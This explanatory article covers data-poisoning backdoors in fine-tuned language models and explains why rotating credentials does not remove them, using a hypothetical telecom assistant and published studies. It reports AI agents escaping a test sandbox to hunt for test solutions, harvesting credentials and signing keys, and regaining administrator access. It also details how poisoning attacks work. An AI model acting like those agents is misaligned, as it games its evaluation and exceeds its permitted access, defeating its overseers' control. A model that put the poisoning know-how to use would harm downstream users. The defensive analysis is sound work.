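# Backdoors planted through fine-tuning data, and why rotating credentials does not remove them

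## What a fine-tuning backdoor is and how it differs from prompt injection

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and it may be a phrase in the input, a date, or something less visible. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the examples that someone else will use to train a model. Fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains an existing general-purpose model on a chosen set of examples, is a convenient target because these sets are small and often come from outside sources.

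*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), taxonomy AI 100-2 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a common reference for definitions. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. Its glossary defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that causes a model to perform a behaviour of the adversary's choosing in response to inputs that follow a particular "backdoor pattern", its term for the trigger.

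### How fine-tuning changes a model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model has two parts: the weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that uses them to produce answers. The code combines the text so far with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Two models with the same code but different weights can behave quite differently, so anyone who wants a lasting change in behaviour will usually try to change the weights.

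Fine-tuning does this with pairs, each made up of an input and the output the developer wants. For a model that follows instructions, the pair is an instruction and a good response to it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a paper on defending such models, lists merged existing datasets, text written by other language models, and collections compiled by hand as the usual sources of these pairs. It warns of poisoning especially where human annotators or open sources supply the data.

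The training program feeds the model an input and measures the probability the model gives to the desired output. From that it computes the loss, a number that is near zero when the probability is high and grows as the probability falls. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of adjustments, the model produces outputs like those in the examples. The program does not check whether an example is true or harmless. It takes the desired outputs from the dataset, so an attacker who can write to the dataset can choose the desired output for a few inputs.

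### Fifty altered dialogues in ten thousand

In a hypothetical case, a telephone company plans to fine-tune a support assistant on 10,000 past dialogues, each pairing a customer's message with a reply that its staff approved. An attacker alters 50 of them. The attacker adds the name of a discontinued tariff, which appears nowhere else in the collection, to all 50 messages and replaces the company's contact address in the replies with one the attacker controls.

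Training is a search for the weights with the smallest total loss, and this is how Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that started research on backdoors in neural networks, write it down. With some of the dialogues altered, the total splits into two sums:

$$
\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(T(x)),\,A(y)\big)\right]
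$$

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ(x) for the model's answer to the message x, y for the approved reply and ℓ for the loss. The attacker uses T to add the tariff's name to the message and A to swap the address in the reply. The first sum has 9,950 terms and is small when the model answers ordinary customers as the staff did. The second has 50 terms and is small when the model gives the attacker's address to anyone who names the tariff. The company sees a single list of 10,000 dialogues, and only the attacker knows which 50 belong to the second sum.

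A made-up example shows why minimising the total loss produces a model that behaves in two different ways. In this example, a reply the model has learned to give has a loss of 0.5, and one it has not learned to give has a loss of 6.

| What the model has learned | Loss on the 9,950 clean dialogues | Loss on the 50 altered ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the company's address | 4,975 | 300 | 5,275 |
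| Always give the attacker's address | 59,700 | 25 | 59,725 |
| Give the attacker's address only when the message names the tariff | 4,975 | 25 | 5,000 |

The conditional rule has the lowest total. The 50 altered dialogues are far too few to change how the model treats customers in general, but the backdoor doesn't require that, because the clean dialogues don't constrain how the model responds to messages that name the tariff. Real training is only an approximate search, as Gu and colleagues point out, so the arithmetic shows which solution has the lowest loss but not whether a given run will reach it. Whether 50 examples are enough has to be tested by experiment.

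The backdoor also depends on the trigger being rare. Suppose 500 of the clean dialogues had mentioned the same tariff, with proper replies. Giving out the attacker's address at every mention would then add 2,750 to the first sum and take only 275 off the second, so training would favour the proper reply unless something else set the 50 poisoned dialogues apart. Vassilev and colleagues include the same requirement in their entry for "trojan", a word people use more or less interchangeably with "backdoor". They say the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the model's ordinary performance suffers and users grow suspicious.

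The company then tests its assistant on 1,000 new dialogues. None of them mentions the old tariff, so the backdoored model answers them as a clean one would and gets the same score. If the attacker altered the data before the company set aside its test dialogues, the test set would also include a few altered dialogues that list the attacker's address as the right answer. The test would then mark the backdoored model correct for giving that address.

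Researchers therefore measure two things. One is performance on ordinary inputs, which Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call clean performance. The other is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, a study of backdoors in AI agents, count an attack as stealthy when both numbers are high, and put the attacker's aim in one line:

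$$
\pi_{\theta'}(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t\in o\\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

After the attack, the model has weights θ′ and follows a malicious policy π† if the trigger t appears anywhere in its observation o, and the normal policy π* otherwise. The attacker knows t and can easily measure how often it triggers the malicious policy, but this is hard for everyone else.

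### From stop signs to instructions

Attacks on training data are older than backdoors. Researchers had already shown, for instance, that an attacker could ruin a spam filter by sending it spam full of words common in legitimate mail. But this kind of attack makes the whole model worse, and Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures will usually expose it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues made the model misbehave only when the input contained a trigger, which left its score on ordinary tests unchanged.

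"BadNets" describes a user who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and checks its accuracy on a private set of pictures before accepting it. If the firm could choose the network's design, it could easily cheat by using one network to classify images, a second to detect the trigger, and a last layer to choose between their outputs. But the user fixes the design, so the firm has to get both functions into one ordinary network through training alone.

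The attack worked. In Gu and colleagues' first experiment, the task was to read handwritten digits and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the clean pictures. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and on pictures with the bright pixel the network failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time. In networks trained for a variant of the attack, where every digit was read as the next one up, they found first-layer filters that responded to the trigger, so training had built something like the second network inside the first.

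The second experiment used American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored networks misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoors were less well hidden than in the digit experiment. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. In the worst of these, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class of sign separately might have become suspicious.

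They then simulated a user who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs by retraining only the last layers on clean pictures. The backdoor survived but was weaker. The sticker lowered the adapted network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% for a network with no backdoor that was adapted the same way. The larger drop of 25% in the paper's abstract comes from a version where they also amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker.

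Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers learned to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an honestly trained network. They expected this because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs specially, and a backdoor is one more instance of that. The argument has held up well, and it explains why a backdoor need not leave any sign of malfunction. The model learns the attacker's rule from its training examples in the same way it learns any other rule.

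The first triggers in language models were meaningless strings of letters that an attacker slipped into a sentence. The work closest to the telephone company's problem is *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Wan, Wallace and colleagues. It concerns instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to carry out requests. Developers were building their datasets for this from public contributions and from what users typed. Wan, Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with much less power than the dishonest firm in *BadNets*. This attacker cannot see the model's weights or influence how training runs, and can only slip some examples (they suggest 50 to 500) into a much larger pool.

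The researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, an open language model from Google, with between 770 million and 11 billion weights. They used ten datasets for judging whether a text is positive or toxic, and put poisoned examples into five of them. The name "James Bond" stood in for any phrase an attacker might choose. They then tested the models on thirteen tasks that were not part of the training. When a hostile or negative text contained the name, the 3-billion and 11-billion-weight models classified it as positive or harmless nearly every time, averaged over the thirteen tasks. Accuracy on regular texts did not change. As few as 100 poisoned examples could produce effects across many tasks.

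That spread across tasks is the important finding. A backdoor in a digit classifier can affect only the one task the classifier performs, but a model that follows instructions applies what it learns in one task to others, including the poisoned behavior. This ability probably explains why the larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the errors the attacker wanted as the 770-million-parameter one.

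The near-total success came from what Wan and colleagues call "dirty-label" poison, examples with false labels, such as negative sentences marked as positive. A careful reader can see that these examples are wrong. Wan and colleagues also tested "clean-label" poison, in which every label is correct and the effect comes from the choice of texts, so a human checker would find nothing wrong. A second 2023 paper, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, studied chatbots that answer open questions, where there is no correct label to check an answer against. The invented company is in roughly this position, because a reply with the wrong contact address looks like any other reply unless the reader happens to know the right one.

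Later attackers, at least in the laboratory, have used many triggers besides names and stickers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, topics and changes of language among the triggers in the literature, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a string. The paper also separates backdoors from safety alignment drift, another kind of damage that fine-tuning can do. A model that has drifted refuses too little or too much across a wide range of inputs, without any trigger. Drift is easier to notice because an ordinary safety test has a fair chance of detecting it.

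### Poisoned data and prompt injection

A different attacker could have carried out the same swindle at the telephone company without touching the training data. Suppose the assistant searches a public help forum before it answers. The attacker posts a message there with an instruction to give customers the attacker's contact address. The assistant reads the post and gives that address to the next customer. This is indirect prompt injection, the kind in which the hostile text comes from a third party rather than the user.

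Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name. They classify attackers by what each can control. Someone who plants a backdoor through fine-tuning data has "training data control", while someone who uses prompt injection has "resource control", meaning control over documents or web pages that the model will take in while it runs. Most of the practical differences between the two attacks follow from this.

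| | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | The training examples, or a source from which the developer collects them | Something the model reads in use, such as a web page, an email or a stored document |
| When the attack happens | Before or during training; the harm comes later, whenever the trigger appears | While the model is in use |
| Where it resides | In the weights, and so in every copy of them | In the hostile text; the weights stay the same |
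| Does it end when the hostile text goes? | No; a model already trained on the text keeps the behaviour | Yes, once the text is gone from the sources and from the conversation |
| Whom it affects | Anyone whose input contains the trigger, in every product that uses the weights | Users whose session takes in the hostile text |
| What a log would show | An ordinary-looking input, then a wrong answer, with no instruction to explain it | The hostile instruction itself, if the log keeps everything the model read |

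The fourth row matters most after an incident. Deleting the forum post ends the problem. But even if the company finds and deletes the 50 altered dialogues and locks the attacker out by replacing every password and key, the assistant will still give the wrong address to the next customer who names the old tariff. Training on the dialogues has already changed the model, and the running system does not refer back to them.

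Attacks through stored documents are harder to classify. Many assistants draw on a permanent store of documents, and Vassilev and colleagues report research in which a single planted document in such a store could steer a model's answers in several harmful ways. The attack is in the document, so removing the document removes it. From outside it still resembles a backdoor, because it has no effect until somebody asks the right question and it persists from day to day. Researchers also call it poisoning. One way to tell an injection from a backdoor is to give the same input, documents included, to a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering. An injected instruction has a good chance of working on the old copy too, but a backdoor from the later training will not work there. An injection can also create a backdoor if a model follows the injected instruction while its developer is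 recording its behaviour to train another model. Boisvert and colleagues distinguish this from a one-off injection by its persistence through the training pipeline.

Defences differ too. Developers try to limit prompt injection by marking untrusted text, filtering instructions out of it, or training models to trust some sources over others. These defences all depend on the attack containing an instruction, but a backdoor trigger need not be one. It can be an innocent phrase, such as the name of a discontinued tariff, which would pass through a filter that looks for commands because it doesn't contain any.

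### Malicious code and edited weights

News about "infected" models often concerns a different threat, which is ordinary malware carried in a model's files. Some model file formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and these instructions run as soon as somebody opens the file. Microsoft treats this as the familiar half of the problem, because adversaries have long tampered with the code of other software. The malware attacks the computer, and can steal files or open a connection to the outside before the model has answered any questions.

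A backdoor acts only through what the model says or, if the model is an agent, does. A scanner that searches the model file for suspicious code won't detect it, because the backdoor consists of ordinary model weights. Saving the model again in a format that holds only weights would remove any malware in the file but leave the backdoor intact. Vassilev and colleagues regard scanning model files as useful against some supply chain risks, but say that finding a poisoned model requires new methods.

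Sources use "model poisoning" to mean different things, so readers need to check which meaning a writer intends. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, uses it to mean embedding a hidden behaviour in the weights during training. Fendley and colleagues reserve it for attacks that change the training procedure itself, and use "data poisoning" when the attacker supplies only data and the victim does the training. The NIST taxonomy at one point applies "model poisoning" to models into which suppliers have inserted malicious code.

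An attacker who has a model's weights can also plant a backdoor by editing them directly instead of training the model on poisoned data. Li and colleagues describe one such method, BadEdit, which needed only about 15 samples. In their tests, however, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones. When such an attack does work, the owner can't find the backdoor's source by inspecting the fine-tuning data, because none of the examples were poisoned.

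## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and what new credentials cannot fix

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of its production systems and gained the kind of access needed to poison other people's training data. Nothing published so far suggests that the intruder did this. The company fixed the vulnerability and replaced its credentials, but this would not have been enough if the intruder had altered a dataset and somebody had trained a model on it.

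According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran the intruder's code on one of the machines, called workers, that process the datasets users upload. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for cloud accounts and computing clusters, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The summary of a later, more exact technical timeline, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists two weaknesses in the program that loads datasets. One let the intruder read the contents of the worker's files, including secrets and tokens, and the other let the intruder run any code.

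The intruders turned out to be many AI agents belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers. OpenAI also reports that they gained access more easily on 10 July, before the break-in, when one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with the other agents.

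Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened its controls and alerts. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. New tokens would lock out anyone holding the old ones, but users would need the review to find out whether somebody had already changed a dataset.

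### What Hugging Face checked

The July disclosure contains two statements about tampering, and the second is stronger. Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the platform). It described its container images and published packages, software that other people install, as "verified clean".

The second statement is based on a comparison of digests, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents that change if the file changes. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a company blog's summary of the later report, explains that the images and packages matched their expected digests. The disclosure mentions no such comparison for user-uploaded models and datasets. By the end of July, Hugging Face was more definite. It wrote that the agents had accessed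 five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass, and that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents obtained write permissions, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that reached its published software. OpenAI's report describes one change, made on 13 July, when an agent modified a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to add the change to the main version). The request was closed and nothing from it went into production. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account unless the review counted only changes that stayed in the code.

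The agents also wrote to some public datasets to store stolen data and pass commands. They seem to have made little effort to damage anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud systems was marked as a trial run, which simulates the action without carrying it out (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). An attacker who wanted to poison a model would have used the same permissions differently.

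### A dataset that runs code and a dataset that teaches

The malicious dataset at Hugging Face did its damage when a server loaded it. Nobody had to train a model on it, and no model learned anything from it. The attack was in the files and settings that control how the server reads the data, so repairing the loader was the right fix.

A poisoned fine-tuning dataset would pass through the repaired loader because it contains only ordinary text. The harm comes when somebody trains a model on it, perhaps months later and on a computer that has no connection with Hugging Face. The incident is easy to misread as data poisoning because news reports may use "malicious dataset" both for a poisoned dataset and for one used to break in. An attacker who breaks in with a dataset can then use the stolen credentials to create a poisoned one.

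### How attackers come by write access

Such credentials have been easy to find for years. In November 2023, Lanyado searched Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub for access tokens that developers had left in public files, and found 1,681 that still worked (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lasso Security, 2023). Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, in 77 cases to organisations' accounts. The tokens let him modify 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. To show that the access was real, he created an empty model repository called "test" under the account from which Meta distributes its Llama models.

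Lanyado told the owners, and many, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day. He reports no sign that anyone had used the tokens for poisoning. Hugging Face had declared an older type of token obsolete and blocked it in its software library, but Lanyado found that these tokens could still download private models after a small change to the library's login function. Hugging Face then fixed this. The 14 credentials that OpenAI's agents picked up in 2026 suggest that users still leave tokens in public places.

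An attacker may also have legitimate access. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The company later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that it accused him of tampering with the code of a training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were shared out. ByteDance said that its official projects and business were unaffected, and Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that it called rumoured losses of tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. These are an employer's allegations, and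 they concern disruption, with no mention of a backdoor. If they are true, someone inside a large AI company interfered with training over two months, and changing passwords would not have stopped him because he was entitled to access.

A stolen key can keep working even after its owner learns that it was exposed. LiteLLM is open-source software that passes requests to many different AI models. The Vanguard USA (2026), summarising the project's own analysis, reports that a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository on 27 May 2026. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, which gave access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. On 21 October the attacker published a malicious version of the software, which was available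 for an hour and 41 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times.

The malicious version stole credentials, and its makers do not appear to have touched any model's weights. Rotating credentials is a sensible response to that kind of attack, provided the owner also revokes the old ones. SOCRadar, a security company, traces an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, in March 2026, to a credential that someone had rotated but not fully revoked.

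LiteLLM (2026) also acknowledges that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the October version. The signature was genuine, but it confirmed only where the software came from, not that it was safe. The same would be true if a company unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data and then signed the weights, because it would compute the signature and the digest from weights that were already compromised.

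None of the reports on these incidents describes anyone using stolen credentials to poison a model in production, but they show that both outsiders and insiders can get the access needed to do it. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the owner of a backdoored model may have no reason to look for a backdoor. Without a public case, the rest of the argument has to use a hypothetical one.

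### A hypothetical: the theft discovered a month later

Suppose the telephone company with the support assistant keeps its 10,000 dialogues in a private dataset on a hosting platform. Every Monday it fine-tunes the assistant from the previous week's weights and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. On Wednesday 3 June an attacker breaks into the platform the way the agents did, finds a credential that can write to the company's dataset, and alters 50 dialogues so that anyone who mentions the discontinued tariff gets the attacker's contact address. Assume that 50 dialogues are enough to create the backdoor. The company trains on the altered dataset on 8, 15, 22 and 29 June. On 3 July the platform discovers the theft and tells its customers.

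The company knows that somebody stole a credential, but not that any dialogue has changed or that the tariff is involved. The table is based on how fine-tuning works and doesn't report measurements from any real company.

| Response step | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate passwords, keys and tokens | The attacker can no longer use the stolen ones to read or write the company's data | The 50 altered dialogues and the weights trained on them |
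| Patch the server | Nobody else can get in through the same flaw | Credentials already stolen, the altered dialogues and the weights |
| Change the system prompt | The standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | The weights, and probably the backdoor |
| Restore the dataset | Future training runs use the original dialogues | The assistant now in service, and any other copies of the altered dataset |
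| Restore an earlier checkpoint | The assistant runs on weights from before the tampering, if the company goes back far enough and nobody has altered the checkpoint | Other copies of the backdoored weights and models built from them; also the altered dataset, if the company has not restored it |

The first two steps belong together. If the company rotates its keys before the platform patches the server, the attacker can steal the new ones, and if the platform only patches the server, the old keys still work. Rotation also has to cover the keys that create other keys. noze reports that the agents at Hugging Face recovered a signing key, the secret a server uses to certify that an access token is genuine, and could then make valid tokens of their own. OpenAI had the same problem on 19 July, when agents running a different model found signing-key material that the earlier agents had left in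 a readable cache, and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Replacing individual tokens would not have helped while that signing key was still valid.

A new system prompt has the least predictable effect. The model's answer depends partly on the prompt, so changing it could weaken the backdoor or do nothing. The company could test this by naming the tariff, but it has no reason to try that phrase. If it knew about the false address, it could instruct the assistant never to give that address, or block it in all outgoing replies. That would protect customers from this payload but would not remove the learned behaviour.

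If the company has a complete history of changes, it can compare the altered dataset with the original before restoring it. It would find 50 dialogues that differ from the originals, all mentioning the same tariff and containing the same unfamiliar address. It would then know the trigger and the payload, and could test every model it owns. Overwriting the altered dataset with a backup before comparing the two would destroy the company's best evidence.

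It is easy to restore the wrong checkpoint because the usual habit is to go back to last week's backup. In this case, the checkpoints of 8, 15 and 22 June all come from training on altered dialogues. The company must go back to the 1 June checkpoint, the newest one from before the tampering, regardless of when it discovered the theft. It also loses a month of legitimate improvements and will want to train again. If it restores the checkpoint on Friday but leaves the altered dialogues in the dataset, Monday's training is likely to put the backdoor back.

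### Why nobody can revoke the trigger

For the attacker, a trigger works much like a password. It is a secret the attacker chose, and it produces special behaviour when someone enters it. A server validates an ordinary access token by checking it against a list or verifying its signature. The owner can delete the token's entry or replace the signing key, and the server will then reject the token. Key-management software, which issues and withdraws such secrets, automates this.

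A language model's response to a trigger is encoded in its weights, so there is no list of triggers from which to delete an entry. When a customer's message contains the name of the tariff, the same weights that process every other message produce a reply with the wrong address. The model does not check against another system whether the phrase is still valid, so new credentials do not disable the backdoor. If the model can read the new credentials, a backdoor designed to disclose secrets could leak them.

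The backdoor in this example is worse than a stolen password in one respect, because the attacker needs no further access. Any customer who asks about the old tariff sets it off. A thief with a stolen token has to connect to the company's systems to use it, which leaves a record and gives the company a chance to refuse the connection.

Once the company learns the trigger, it can filter incoming messages for the tariff's name. This is the nearest thing to revocation, and it may be worth doing as a stopgap. But the filter doesn't cover copies of the weights run elsewhere, and a misspelling or translation of the name might get past it and still trigger the backdoor.

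### Where the poison can remain

By July the company in the example may have many things that derive from the altered dialogues, and each needs separate attention:

- Copies of the dataset. Training machines often keep a local copy, called a cache, to avoid downloading the same files again. Backups and engineers' laptops may hold others. The agents in OpenAI's systems did something similar with software. They placed content of their own in a cache under the name of a trusted container image, so that later requests for the image could have received theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job loaded it.
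- Checkpoints saved after the altered data first went into training, including copies that the company has sent to customers or to a second data centre.
- Adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed, and stores in a separate file; LoRA is the common kind. If the company trained an adapter on the altered dialogues, the backdoor is in that small file, and the underlying model is still clean. If it trained a new adapter on top of the backdoored assistant, the original backdoor is still in the weights underneath, although the adapter may change how it behaves.
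- Merged models. Developers sometimes combine the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. This can weaken a backdoor or carry it into the new model, and the merged file gives no indication of which has happened.
- Models trained on the assistant's outputs. The company might use June's conversations to teach a smaller, cheaper model. If twelve customers mentioned the old tariff that month, the logs now contain twelve new dialogues with the attacker's address in the reply. The attacker never touched them, and restoring the original dataset does nothing about them.

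Finding every copy and descendant of a model is difficult even for a company with every reason to look. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided to shut down the family of research models that had been mainly responsible. It did so because of the models' behaviour, not poisoning, but it still had to trace their copies and descendants. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family was shut down and the weights were locked away. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the models derived from the one at issue. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the family, which had been receiving little traffic and had been missed in the earlier search.

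## How few poisoned examples are enough

The attacker at the telephone company altered 50 of 10,000 dialogues, assuming that 50 would be enough. Researchers used to express such figures as a share of the data. If an attacker always needed to alter 0.5% of the dialogues, they would have to alter 5,000 in a dataset of a million, and a developer could get some protection just by collecting more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that a larger dataset gives very little protection. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

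### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues ran their largest experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

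The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, at every model size. The researchers measured its success by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable words. After the trigger, perplexity rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

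### The fine-tuning experiments

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the telephone company's situation. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and tried to train it to comply with harmful requests that contained a three-word trigger. Their datasets mixed ordinary instructions and helpful answers with harmful questions, which were paired with harmful answers if they contained the trigger and with refusals if they didn't.

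The experiments behind the published counts of poisoned examples always included an equal number of refusals. Without the refusals, the model might have learned to answer every harmful question, which an ordinary safety test would have exposed. An attacker whose target dataset contains no refusals might therefore have to add them too, and the counts don't include them.

The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Each model went through its dataset once, and the researchers ran each setting five times. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data around them. They fitted a formula to the results:

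$$
\text{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example moves the exponent 14% closer to zero, so a larger n soon makes little difference. According to the formula, the attack reaches 80% success with about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that many formulas would fit the same data, so the flat trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

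In the same test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of how the service trains a model. Another backdoor, which made the model answer English questions in German, passed an 80% success rate somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, where cost limited most settings to a single run.

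The arithmetic shows how different this is from a fixed share:

| Size of dataset | 50 poisoned examples as a share | 90 poisoned examples as a share | Examples needed if the attack required a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 9% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 500 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 5,000 |

Poisoning the large dataset still takes between 50 and 90 examples. Someone who had tested the attack only on the small dataset might have concluded that it takes 5% of the data, or 5,000 examples in the large one. Nolan (2025), writing in *Fortune*, quotes a warning that defenders should stop relying on dataset size alone. The telephone company's 50 altered dialogues in 10,000 are at the low end of the range for the German backdoor, so the assumption was plausible, although this study did not test a false contact address.

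*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different kind of model, a classifier that screens for harmful content. A small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set.

### Why the number matters more than the share

A likely explanation is that more clean data adds training steps without making the poisoned steps any smaller. The training program adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and the Llama experiments used batches of 32. A dataset of 1,000 makes about 31 batches, so 50 poisoned examples put one or two in each. A dataset of 100,000 makes 3,125 batches, and only about one in 63 contains a poisoned example. In both cases, a poisoned example is one of 32 in its batch, so it has a similar influence on that adjustment. The clean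 batches in between are unlikely to weaken the backdoor much because they contain no triggered inputs.

Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. They base this on experiments that resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same batch. That fits the explanation, because each batch produces only one adjustment. They leave the question for further work.

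### Order and training settings

The order of the examples also affects the attack. In experiments with Llama, Souly and colleagues found that the same poisoned examples worked better scattered at random through the dataset than gathered at the beginning or the end. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, which scatters the examples without any effort from the attacker.

Poisoned examples at the beginning of training were mostly ineffective because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor. At the end of training, 100 or more poisoned examples worked about as well as scattered ones, but smaller numbers failed. The late attack also required the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, to stay constant. Many developers lower this rate as training goes on, and when the researchers did the same, poisoned examples at the end no longer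 worked.

Twenty poisoned examples at the beginning of training created a backdoor that later clean training did not completely remove, but to the researchers' surprise, twenty at the end did not create one. The researchers suspect that the clean training had changed the weights so that the backdoor was harder to learn. In support of this, the late attack needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000. The amount of clean data therefore matters when all the poison comes last, and "near-constant" best describes the number of poisoned examples needed when the data is shuffled.

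The learning rate had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 examples, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth of the highest. Lowering the learning rate makes the attack harder, but the model also learns less from the legitimate examples.

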